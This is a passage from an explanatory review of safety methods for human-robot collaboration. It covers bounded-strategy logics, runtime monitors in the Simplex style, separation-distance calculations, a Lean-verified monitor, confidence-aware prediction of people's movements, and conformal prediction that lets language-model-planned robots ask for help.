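| NatSTV | 12 | 3 | 10 | 313 seconds |
| NatSTV | 14 | 3 | 10 | Timed out |
| Qwen3-32B with VITAMIN | 6 | 2 | 3 | 70 seconds |
| Qwen3-32B with VITAMIN | 20 | 5 | 10 | 120 seconds |
| Qwen3-32B with VITAMIN | 50 | 11 | 100 | 200 seconds |

The language model gave the right result in 92 percent of 1,411 test cases. In 41 cases it proposed a list that VITAMIN rejected, which is harmless. In 72 cases it proposed nothing although ATL showed that some strategy existed, perhaps one too long for the bound. A positive answer from this method is as reliable as VITAMIN, but a negative answer doesn't prove that no strategy exists within the bound, and the designer would change the panel because of a negative answer at k = 2. For bounds that small,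 an exhaustive search is feasible and clearly better.

### Plans that run out of energy

Even a short plan can fail if a robot lacks the energy for it. *Model-Checking for Resource-Bounded ATL with Production and Consumption of Resources* (Alechina, Logan and colleagues, 2018) presents a logic called RB±ATL, in which each action can use up or produce resources such as energy or messages. Its formulas state what a group can guarantee with a given starting supply. The supply must cover the plan at every step, so a robot cannot spend energy it doesn't yet have and recharge later.

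One of their examples can be recast with a battery. A robot needs 5 units of energy to lift a beam off somebody. It has 3 units and one charging token, and charging uses the token and adds 2 units. The robot charges once and lifts the beam. If it starts with an empty battery, it fails alone, but a second robot can help by turning 1 unit of energy back into a token. Each round of charging and recovering the token gains 1 unit, so the fourth charge brings the battery to 5.

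The checking program looks for loops, where the agents return to a state they have already been in. If they return with more of one resource and no less of any other, they can repeat the loop indefinitely, so the program treats that resource as unlimited. If they return with no gain, it abandons the path. Alechina and colleagues prove that this procedure always ends with an answer, but also that the memory it needs can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. With a single resource, the memory grows only polynomially, so a designer who cares mostly about the battery should model only that.

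RB±ATL also assumes that every agent can always stay idle without using resources. That suits a parked cart, but a hovering drone uses energy while it waits. Waiting also takes time for every agent, so a designer who wants to include a time budget has to add a countdown to the model's states.

RB±ATL does not limit how complicated a plan can be. *When Natural Strategies Meet Fuzziness and Resource-Bounded Actions (Extended Version)* (Aruta, Improta and colleagues, 2025) combines the bound k on plan complexity with a budget that agents can spend but not refill. Its logic, HumanATL[F], also lets a property be partly true, on a scale from 0 to 1. "A and B" is as true as the less true of the two, so ample clearance cannot make up for excessive speed. If k and the budget are fixed, the checking time again grows polynomially with the size of the model.

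In one test case, a drone must carry an object to a rescue zone while avoiding a hostile drone. Moving right uses 3 units of charge, climbing uses 2, and the battery holds 5. The plan has two rules: move right if the hostile drone is not too close, and otherwise climb. Using each rule once empties the battery exactly as the drone arrives. This satisfies the formula, but a gust of wind would be enough to ruin the plan, so someone designing a real system should set the energy limit well below the battery's capacity.

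A plan can meet limits on rule length and energy even if the robot lacks the computing power to work it out. *Computationally Feasible Strategies* (Dima and Jamroga, 2023) proposes a further limit that requires the agents to be able to produce the strategy with a program whose use of computing resources stays within a given class.

### Assuming that people pursue their goals well

ATL allows everyone outside the group to do anything. If the worker is outside the group, the arm has to stay safe even if the worker deliberately climbs into its path, and a useful design may fail this test. Rational verification is less demanding because it checks a system only against behaviour that serves the other agents' goals. Rational synthesis builds a system that passes this check. Bruyère, Grandmont and Raskin argue in *As Soon as Possible but Rationally* (2024) that identifying what people or sophisticated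 robots want is often easier than modelling in detail how they operate.

Bruyère and colleagues study games in which each agent tries to reach a target at the lowest cost. They define rational behaviour either as a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent could do better by changing its own strategy alone, or as Pareto-optimality, in which the agents cooperate and none could do better without another doing worse. Building a system is harder than checking one. With two or more independent agents in a Nash equilibrium, building one takes at least exponential time in the worst case, and they leave open whether any algorithm can always determine if a suitable system exists.

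Modeling the worker as rational can expose bad incentives. Suppose clearing a jam takes 20 seconds if the worker presses "hold" first and 12 seconds if not, and the worker wants only to finish quickly. A rational worker would skip "hold", so the check detects the danger. But if the designer also assumes the worker wants to avoid injury, the modeled worker never reaches in while the arm is moving. A cell without a light curtain would then pass the check, even though a real worker who forgets to press "hold" could lose a hand.

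Tired and hurried people are the most likely to act against their own goals. In slides on their NatSTV tool, Kamiński, Kurpiewski and Jamroga (2025) note that people make mistakes, ignore instructions and skip procedures that are too complex or take too long. Designers can use rational verification, which assumes that people act rationally, to look for tempting shortcuts, but they should not remove a safeguard just because a rational person would not need it.

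NatATL has a related weakness, because it assumes that the agents in the group follow their rules perfectly. If the worker at the three-button panel forgets the rule about loaded grippers, they will follow the next rule, cut the power and drop the housing. The one-button design also fails if the worker forgets to press the button. Of the four designs, only the automatic stop stays safe if the worker forgets a rule. The designer should therefore check what happens when someone forgets a rule on a short list, just as for any other procedure.

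### Does the length of a list measure effort?

The bound k is useful only if longer lists are harder for people. Jamroga and colleagues cite experiments on concept learning in which the difficulty people reported was often directly proportional to the length of the shortest formula for the concept. This is evidence that length matters, but learning which objects belong to a category is different from choosing a button while an alarm is sounding, and the experiments do not show what value of k is safe.

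The tools' developers have not shown how complex a plan people can follow. Aruta, Malvone and Murano stopped at k = 10 because they thought people would struggle to track more than ten rules, but they give no evidence for this. They also confuse the number of rules with the number of symbols. The first ticket-machine list, for example, has three rules but a size of 13. Aruta, Improta and colleagues make the same mistake in their drone example, where they give a two-rule plan a complexity of 2, although their own definition would make it 3. They tested their tool on computer models, not on people following the rules, and they call for measures of simplicity that go beyond the length of conditions.

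Length also depends on which properties the modeller names. Adding a green "normal" lamp to the three-button panel would replace "no alarm" with a single symbol and cut the size from 5 to 4, though the worker's job would hardly change. A modeller could also define "type B emergency" by twenty measurements and still count it as one symbol. The designer should therefore count a property as one symbol only if the worker can see or hear it directly.

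Two lists of the same length can also differ greatly in difficulty. A rule that the worker uses every hour is easier to recall than one they last used in training, as Bainbridge's work on fading skills would suggest. A control-room crew with a written procedure can follow a very long list if they have time to read it. Length is probably most informative when people must act from memory and the designer is comparing versions of the same panel.

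An employer could find a suitable k by experiment. Workers would practise with panels that need lists of size 2, 4 and 5, then respond to surprise alarms in a simulator at the end of a shift, in some cases weeks after training. If 98 percent pressed the right button in time with the one-button panel and 80 percent with the three-button panel, the employer would have evidence for letting the controller choose how to stop.

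## What can be guaranteed during operation when the models are wrong?

Model checking before deployment covers only the behaviour that the designer put into the model, and a worker may do something else. Some protection therefore has to work during operation, using current measurements. A runtime monitor provides this protection by watching the system and triggering a safe response when a stated condition fails.

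### An unverified controller with a verified fallback

The Simplex architecture, which dates from the 1990s, lets engineers use a controller that they cannot verify, by adding a small trusted mechanism like the one that Foster recommends for AI agents. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes its parts: a main controller, a monitor, a backup controller and a switch. In the assembly cell they would work like this:

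1. The AI model proposes the arm's next movement.
2. The monitor calculates whether the arm could still stop in time after making that movement.
3. If it could, the arm makes the movement.
4. If not, the switch hands control to the fallback, which brakes the arm.

Engineers only have to verify the monitor, the switch and the fallback, which can be tiny compared with the model. According to *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017), the system then stays under proper control even if the advanced controller has bugs. Auto GCAS applies much the same idea, with a fighter pilot in place of the advanced controller. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) still builds on Simplex because realistic learned systems can't yet be completely verified.

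### When must the fallback take over?

The separation formula in the robot standard gives the distance at which an arm must start to react. A monitor that checks only at intervals has to act earlier, because the arm and the worker keep moving until the next check.

To include this delay, let T be the safety system's reaction time plus the interval between checks. Write v for the arm's speed, vₕ for the worker's and C for sensor error. If the arm then brakes at a steady rate a, as in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (2026), it stops after v/a seconds and v²/2a metres. It may continue only if the measured distance S satisfies

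S ≥ vT + v²/2a + vₕ(T + v/a) + C.

The gearbox arm moves at 1 metre per second, reacts in 0.1 seconds and brakes at 2.5 metres per second squared. If the monitor checks only every 0.1 seconds, the arm can travel 0.2 metres before braking and another 0.2 metres while braking, taking 0.6 seconds in total. A worker approaching at 1.6 metres per second covers 0.96 metres in that time. Because the sensor may also be wrong by 0.1 metres, the arm needs a separation of 1.46 metres from the worker.

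A monitor can also slow the arm instead of stopping it. Solving the condition for v gives the highest safe speed at each distance:

v = √(vₕ² + (aT)² + 2a(S − C)) − aT − vₕ.

| Distance to the worker | Highest safe speed |
|---|---|
| 1.46 metres | 1.00 metre per second |
| 1.20 metres | 0.78 metres per second |
| 0.80 metres | 0.41 metres per second |
| 0.42 metres | 0 |

Many cells use a simpler rule. In *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026), a laser scanner measures the distance, and the arm's speed falls linearly from the edge of a warning zone to the edge of a stop zone. With edges at 1.46 and 0.42 metres, the arm in the gearbox cell would always stay at or below the safe speed, so the simpler rule would reduce production slightly without making the cell less safe.

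Such monitoring can slow production only modestly. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) describes surrounding each link of a robot with a protective sphere that grows as the robot speeds up. Monitoring with these spheres added 11 percent to production time compared with never intervening.

The guarantee depends on the values used in the formula, including the assumed speed of an approaching person. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) assumes that people approach at no more than 0.8 metres per second, because the workspace is small. That assumption would let the gearbox arm run at full speed 1.2 metres from the worker. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) cites a standard that uses 2 metres per second for a reaching hand, which would limit the arm to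 0.62 metres per second at the same distance. The higher figure is closer to how a worker would move when lunging for a falling bearing.

Brakes and sensors also change with heat, load, wear and dirt. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) works through an example in which the distance a robot must keep from a person rises from about 1.90 to 2.86 metres. Weaker braking accounts for 0.70 metres of the increase, a reaction 60 milliseconds slower for 0.156, and extra sensor error for 0.10. A robot 2 metres from a person would pass the original test but be 0.86 metres too close after the changes. The monitor should therefore use the weakest braking engineers have recently measured, not the figure measured at installation.

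### What LeanSafeHRC proves

A correct formula does not help if the program that applies it contains a mistake. Adnan Rashid's *LeanSafeHRC* (November 2026) is a monitor written in Lean, a language that lets a computer both run programs and check proofs about them. Because the proofs are about the same definitions that run, nobody has to show separately that the running program matches the proven one.

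The monitor receives the distance to the person, the robot's speed, the contact force, whether a person is present and whether there is an emergency signal. It classifies the distance as safe, warning or danger. Excessive speed or force can raise the risk level but never lower it, and an emergency signal sets it to the maximum. Each level then has one response:

| Risk | Response |
|---|---|
| Safe | Continue |
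| Warning | Reduce speed |
| Danger | Protective stop |
| Emergency | Emergency stop |

Rashid proved that three main properties hold for every possible input. The monitor never chooses a response that its policy forbids at the current risk level. It lets the robot continue unrestricted only when the risk level is safe. It always picks the mildest response the policy allows, so it never stops the robot when slowing down would satisfy the policy.

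The assembly case runs the monitor on seven situations. The monitor lets the robot continue when nobody is there or the person is far enough away. It slows the robot if the person enters the warning zone or the robot moves too fast, and stops it if the person comes too close or the contact force is too high. An emergency signal triggers an emergency stop even though the distance, speed and force are all normal. Lean checked a proof of the whole sequence of results.

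These proofs rule out programming errors in the decision logic, but that logic is simple enough to fit in a small table, and the proofs don't address the harder questions. The theorems hold for any distance thresholds, even a stop distance of one centimetre. "Reduce speed" doesn't specify a speed, and the monitor checks each moment separately, without predicting where the person will be. A designer would have to supply the speed and the prediction from a calculation like the one for the gearbox arm.

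The proofs also don't cover sensing. If a camera misses a worker and reports that nobody is present, the monitor can apply its rules correctly and still let the robot continue. Rashid has not yet connected the monitor to a physical robot or live sensors, and leaves quantitative and probabilistic risk to future work. LeanSafeHRC is a sound way to build one component of a safe cell, but the seven situations are too few and too simple to provide evidence about accidents.

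### Predicting people while doubting the prediction

A robot that reacts only to distance slows down for everyone nearby, including people who are walking away. Predicting where people are going lets a robot plan around them, but the prediction may be wrong.

*Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) describes a robot that estimates how far to trust its predictions of a walking person. It models the person with the β formula, in which a high β makes the person very likely to take the most direct route to a goal and a β of zero makes every direction equally likely. The paper treats β as a measure of how well the model fits the person, not of how rational the person is. For example, someone who steps around spilled coffee is behaving sensibly, but looks erratic to a robot that has not detected the coffee.

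After each observed movement, the robot updates its belief in each value of β by Bayes' rule:

new belief in β ∝ P(movement | β) × old belief in β.

Suppose a worker can step in eight directions. Under a high β, the worker continues straight ahead with probability 99.3 percent and steps in each other direction with probability 0.1 percent. Under a β of zero, each direction has probability 12.5 percent. If the robot is 95 percent confident in the high β and gives the other 5 percent to zero, it calculates a 0.7 percent probability that the worker will step left. That is below the 1 percent collision risk that Fisac and colleagues accepted, so the robot may plan to use the space on the worker's left.

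Now the worker steps to the right. The robot's belief in the high value drops from 95 to 13 percent, and the probability of a step to the left rises to 11 percent, so the robot must keep clear of both sides. That probability falls below 1 percent again only after the worker has taken three ordinary steps straight ahead. The margin widens quickly, but only after the surprising movement, so the method cannot protect a worker whose first surprising step leads straight into the robot.

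Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them to a simulated drone. When people walked around a spill that the drone's model did not include, the drone that updated β almost always kept a safe distance, and it arrived sooner than drones with a fixed high or low β. When people headed for an unknown goal, all three drones kept similar distances, but the one that updated β was several seconds faster. The recorded people could not react to the simulated drone, so these tests left out one difficulty of a shared workspace. Fisac and colleagues also flew a real drone around a person as a demonstration.

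The stated collision risk is also optimistic. To save computing time, Fisac and colleagues treat the highest risk at any single moment as the risk of the whole path. A path with an independent 1 percent risk at each of ten moments would be rated at 1 percent, although its total risk is almost 10 percent. They argue that the robot constantly replans and can correct its course. This is reasonable as long as the robot has time to do so.

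Eight years later, Lu, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation*, tested the approach on a wheeled robot among up to five people. They represented each person's possible futures with 8,192 simulated walkers and computed them in parallel on a graphics processor. This produced 125 predictions a second for one person and 11 a second in the trial with five. The robot moved at up to 1.1 metres per second, more than four times the planned speed of Fisac's drone.

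At first the robot was too cautious, because the predictions filled most of the free space in the room. Lu and colleagues fixed this by having the model assign almost no probability to fast movement by anyone standing still. This makes the robot more useful, but the predictions no longer cover a person who suddenly runs. They report near-misses between the robot and people, attribute them to tracking errors and to people not moving as the model expected, and recommend adding reachability methods.

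### Preparing for anything a person could do

Reachability analysis computes every state a system could reach, however unlikely. Fisac and colleagues already used it for the drone itself, calculating how far it could stray from its planned path and keeping that whole region clear. For a person, the simplest version assumes only a top speed, so the person could be anywhere within a circle that grows with time.

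A worst-case prediction of where a person could go quickly covers a lot of space. Lu and colleagues predicted three seconds ahead in a room of 9.6 by 5.4 metres. A person starting in the middle and moving at 1.6 metres per second could reach everything except the corners in that time. A robot that had to avoid everywhere the person could reach would hardly move.

A monitor only has to cover the time until the robot has stopped. For the gearbox arm this is 0.6 seconds, in which the worker can move about a metre. The designer can therefore base the arm's route on predictions and its braking on the worst case. Wrong predictions make the arm stop more often, but the worker is still protected as long as they move no faster than the assumed top speed and the sensor and brakes work as specified. The guarantee is that the arm will have stopped before anybody reaches it, although someone could still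 run into the stationary arm.

Prediction can also recover some of the lost production without weakening the monitor. In *Learning-Based Safety-Aware Task Scheduling for Efficient Human-Robot Collaboration*, Faroni, Spanò and colleagues (2025) trained a network to predict how much a cell's safety system would slow the robot during each available task. The robot then chose the task with the smallest expected slowdown. This significantly reduced cycle times in a packaging cell. The network has no control over the safety system, so a bad prediction can only slow production.

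### Asking when more than one action is plausible

A robot that keeps its distance from a worker can still misunderstand what the worker wants. If the worker says "pass me the housing" and the rack holds a large one and a small one, the robot should ask which one to pass. A language model's own confidence is a poor guide to when the robot should ask.

Conformal prediction uses past cases to correct for this. Suppose an engineer collects 19 earlier instructions with known correct actions and notes the probability the model gave each correct action. Each case's score is 1 minus that probability. For the robot to keep the correct action 90 percent of the time, the engineer takes the 18th smallest score. If that score is 0.7, the robot keeps every action to which the model gives a probability of at least 0.3.

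For "pass me the housing", the model might give 0.48 to the large one and 0.41 to the small one. The robot keeps both, so it asks. For "pass me the large housing", only one action might pass, in which case the robot carries it out. The method works because a new instruction from the same source is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 20th by score, so it has at least an 18 in 20 chance of scoring no higher than the 18th.

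In *Robots That Ask For Help*, Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) introduced this method for robots that plan with language models and called it KnowNo. The model proposes several actions, and the program adds "an option not listed here". In plans with several steps, each past plan counts as one case and takes the score of its worst step, so the guarantee covers the whole plan. The team tested KnowNo on a real robot arm that sorted toy food according to a person's partly stated preferences, with a target of 75 percent. The comparison method adds options, starting with the most likely, until their probabilities reach a set total.

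| Method | Tasks completed | Steps with a request for help | Tasks with a request for help |
|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo | 74% | 58% | 92% |
| Adding up probabilities | 72% | 72% | 100% |
| Never asking | 38% | 0% | 0% |

Asking for help nearly doubled the success rate, although the robot needed help on almost every task. The guarantee holds even with a poor language model, because the robot then keeps more options and asks more often. With GPT-3.5, the planner in a simulated kitchen still met its 85 percent target but asked for help in 86 percent of cases.

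### What the coverage guarantee leaves out

The 90 percent in the housing example is an average over cases. If unusual hazards made up a tenth of the cases, a robot could choose wrongly in all of them and still meet the target by choosing correctly in the rest. A misplaced bolt and a crushed hand also each count as one failure. A person can halt the robot when several wrong options pass, but if only one option passes and it is wrong, the robot carries it out without asking.

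These targets are far too low for decisions that can injure someone. An engineer who wants at most one miss in 10,000 needs at least 9,999 past cases. Ren and colleagues needed about an hour and a half to label 400 single-step cases, so labelling 9,999 would take about 37 hours. That is feasible, but the robot must then keep every option that scores as well as the worst of those cases, so it might ask about nearly everything.

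KnowNo's guarantee covers the plan and assumes that the robot can carry it out. In tests with a mobile robot in a real kitchen, 87 percent of plans were correct but only 76 percent of tasks succeeded, below the 85 percent target.

*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) addresses this gap with a system that draws ten possible movements from the robot's controller and predicts the result of each. A vision-language model then compares descriptions of the results with the instruction, and its options always include "none of the above". If the only option that passes is a movement, the robot makes it. If several options pass, the robot asks a question. If only "none of the above" passes, it asks a person for a physical correction, which also becomes training data.

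On a real Franka arm, asking questions raised success on ambiguous instructions 15 percentage points above that of a similar system that did not calibrate its confidence. When the arm sorted cups, people had to intervene during 6 percent of the steps, compared with 10 percent when they watched and stepped in whenever they saw fit. When it inserted a table leg, the figures were 5 and 6 percent. Yuan and colleagues checked the 85 percent coverage target on only 40 cases per task, so the true coverage could easily differ from the measured coverage by 10 points.

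*Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Liu, Haghbayan et al., 2026) calibrates on failures of the whole task instead, so execution errors also count. The robot asks an expert whenever its predicted error exceeds a threshold. The method tests each candidate threshold in many complete runs and accepts it only if so few failures would be unlikely at the maximum permitted failure rate. For example, suppose there are ten candidate thresholds, failures must stay below 10 percent, and the chance of wrongly accepting any threshold is limited to 10 percent. The method then accepts a threshold only if the robot fails in at most 3 of 100 runs. The method raised average success by 9 to 11 percentage points, but only in simulation.

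Other researchers are less convinced that conformal prediction suits robots that choose a long series of movements. *INSIGHT* (2025) trained a separate model to detect when a robot needs help. It found conformal prediction useful mainly as a baseline for diagnosis and got its best results from training on detailed human labels.

### When stopping is dangerous

Braking is a good fallback for a robot arm, but a car that stops in a motorway lane may be hit from behind. If two cars travel at 30 metres per second with equally good brakes and the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to respond, the gap between them must be at least 45 metres to avoid a collision. A monitor that checks only the road ahead would allow an emergency stop even if a lorry were 20 metres behind.

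Waiting can also be unworkable. *Formalizing and Guaranteeing Human-Robot Interaction* (Kress-Gazit, Eder and colleagues, 2020) points out that the safest way to merge onto a highway is to wait until no other vehicle is near, which is not reasonable on a busy road. Stopping a walking robot by cutting its power may make it fall over. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* notes that a humanoid's stopping time depends on its stride and on balancing software that nobody has certified.

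Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) proved in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* that checking the fallback during operation can replace verifying it in advance. Before each action, the monitor needs a complete escape plan that is safe from the state the action would lead to. If it cannot find one, the system follows the last plan that passed the check. A car would therefore start to merge only if it had already found a safe way to finish or abandon the manoeuvre. This is a better rule than "stop when in doubt", but the plan's safety still depends on assumptions about what other drivers will do.

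A fallback is easy to overlook. For example, when one of the two planners on Lu and colleagues' robot could not find a collision-free path within a tenth of a second, the robot kept following its previous path. Braking would have been safer in a room full of people.

### When conditions change

Conformal prediction requires the new cases to come from the same source as the old ones. If the factory introduces a third size of housing, the 19 old instructions are a poor guide to how often the robot will misunderstand the new ones. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that the assumption is also less plausible when decisions come in sequence.

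A guarantee can also fail when the robot improves or when people change how they use it. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that changing the safety margins changes how the robots behave, which may invalidate the guarantee used to set those margins. Yuan and colleagues recalibrate after each round of training for a similar reason. Kress-Gazit and colleagues observe that operators grow less cautious as they get used to a machine, so a worker who knows that the robot will ask may start giving vaguer instructions.

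An employer can look for such changes by checking a random sample of decisions, including those where the robot did not ask for help. If the robot is allowed to miss the right action in at most 10 percent of cases, and it misses at exactly that rate, a sample of 100 would contain 17 or more misses only about 2 percent of the time. Changes in people's habits affect a worst-case monitor less, because it assumes only a top speed, but its brakes and sensors also need regular checks.

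### When the person is wrong or late

Ren and colleagues state that their guarantee requires people to help faithfully, and they leave human error to future work. The effect of errors is easy to estimate. If the robot asks in a share h of cases and people answer a share e of those requests wrongly, the guaranteed success rate falls from 1 − ε, where ε is the permitted failure rate, to

1 − ε − he.

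In the kitchen test, the target was 85 percent and the robot asked in 67 percent of cases. If people answered one request in 20 wrongly, the guarantee would fall to just under 82 percent. A tired reviewer who answered one in five wrongly would lower it to about 72 percent. Frequent questions also use up review capacity, which is likely to increase e.

The formula leaves out the time it takes to get an answer. In the simulations by Liu and colleagues, the expert's action is available as soon as the robot asks for it. A real worker may be holding a bearing or talking to somebody, and the original one-second budget would run out before the robot had finished its question. The arm should therefore ask only from a state in which it can safely wait, and stay there if nobody answers. The monitor also has to keep running after the answer arrives, because a worker who says "go ahead" may still have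 a hand in the way.
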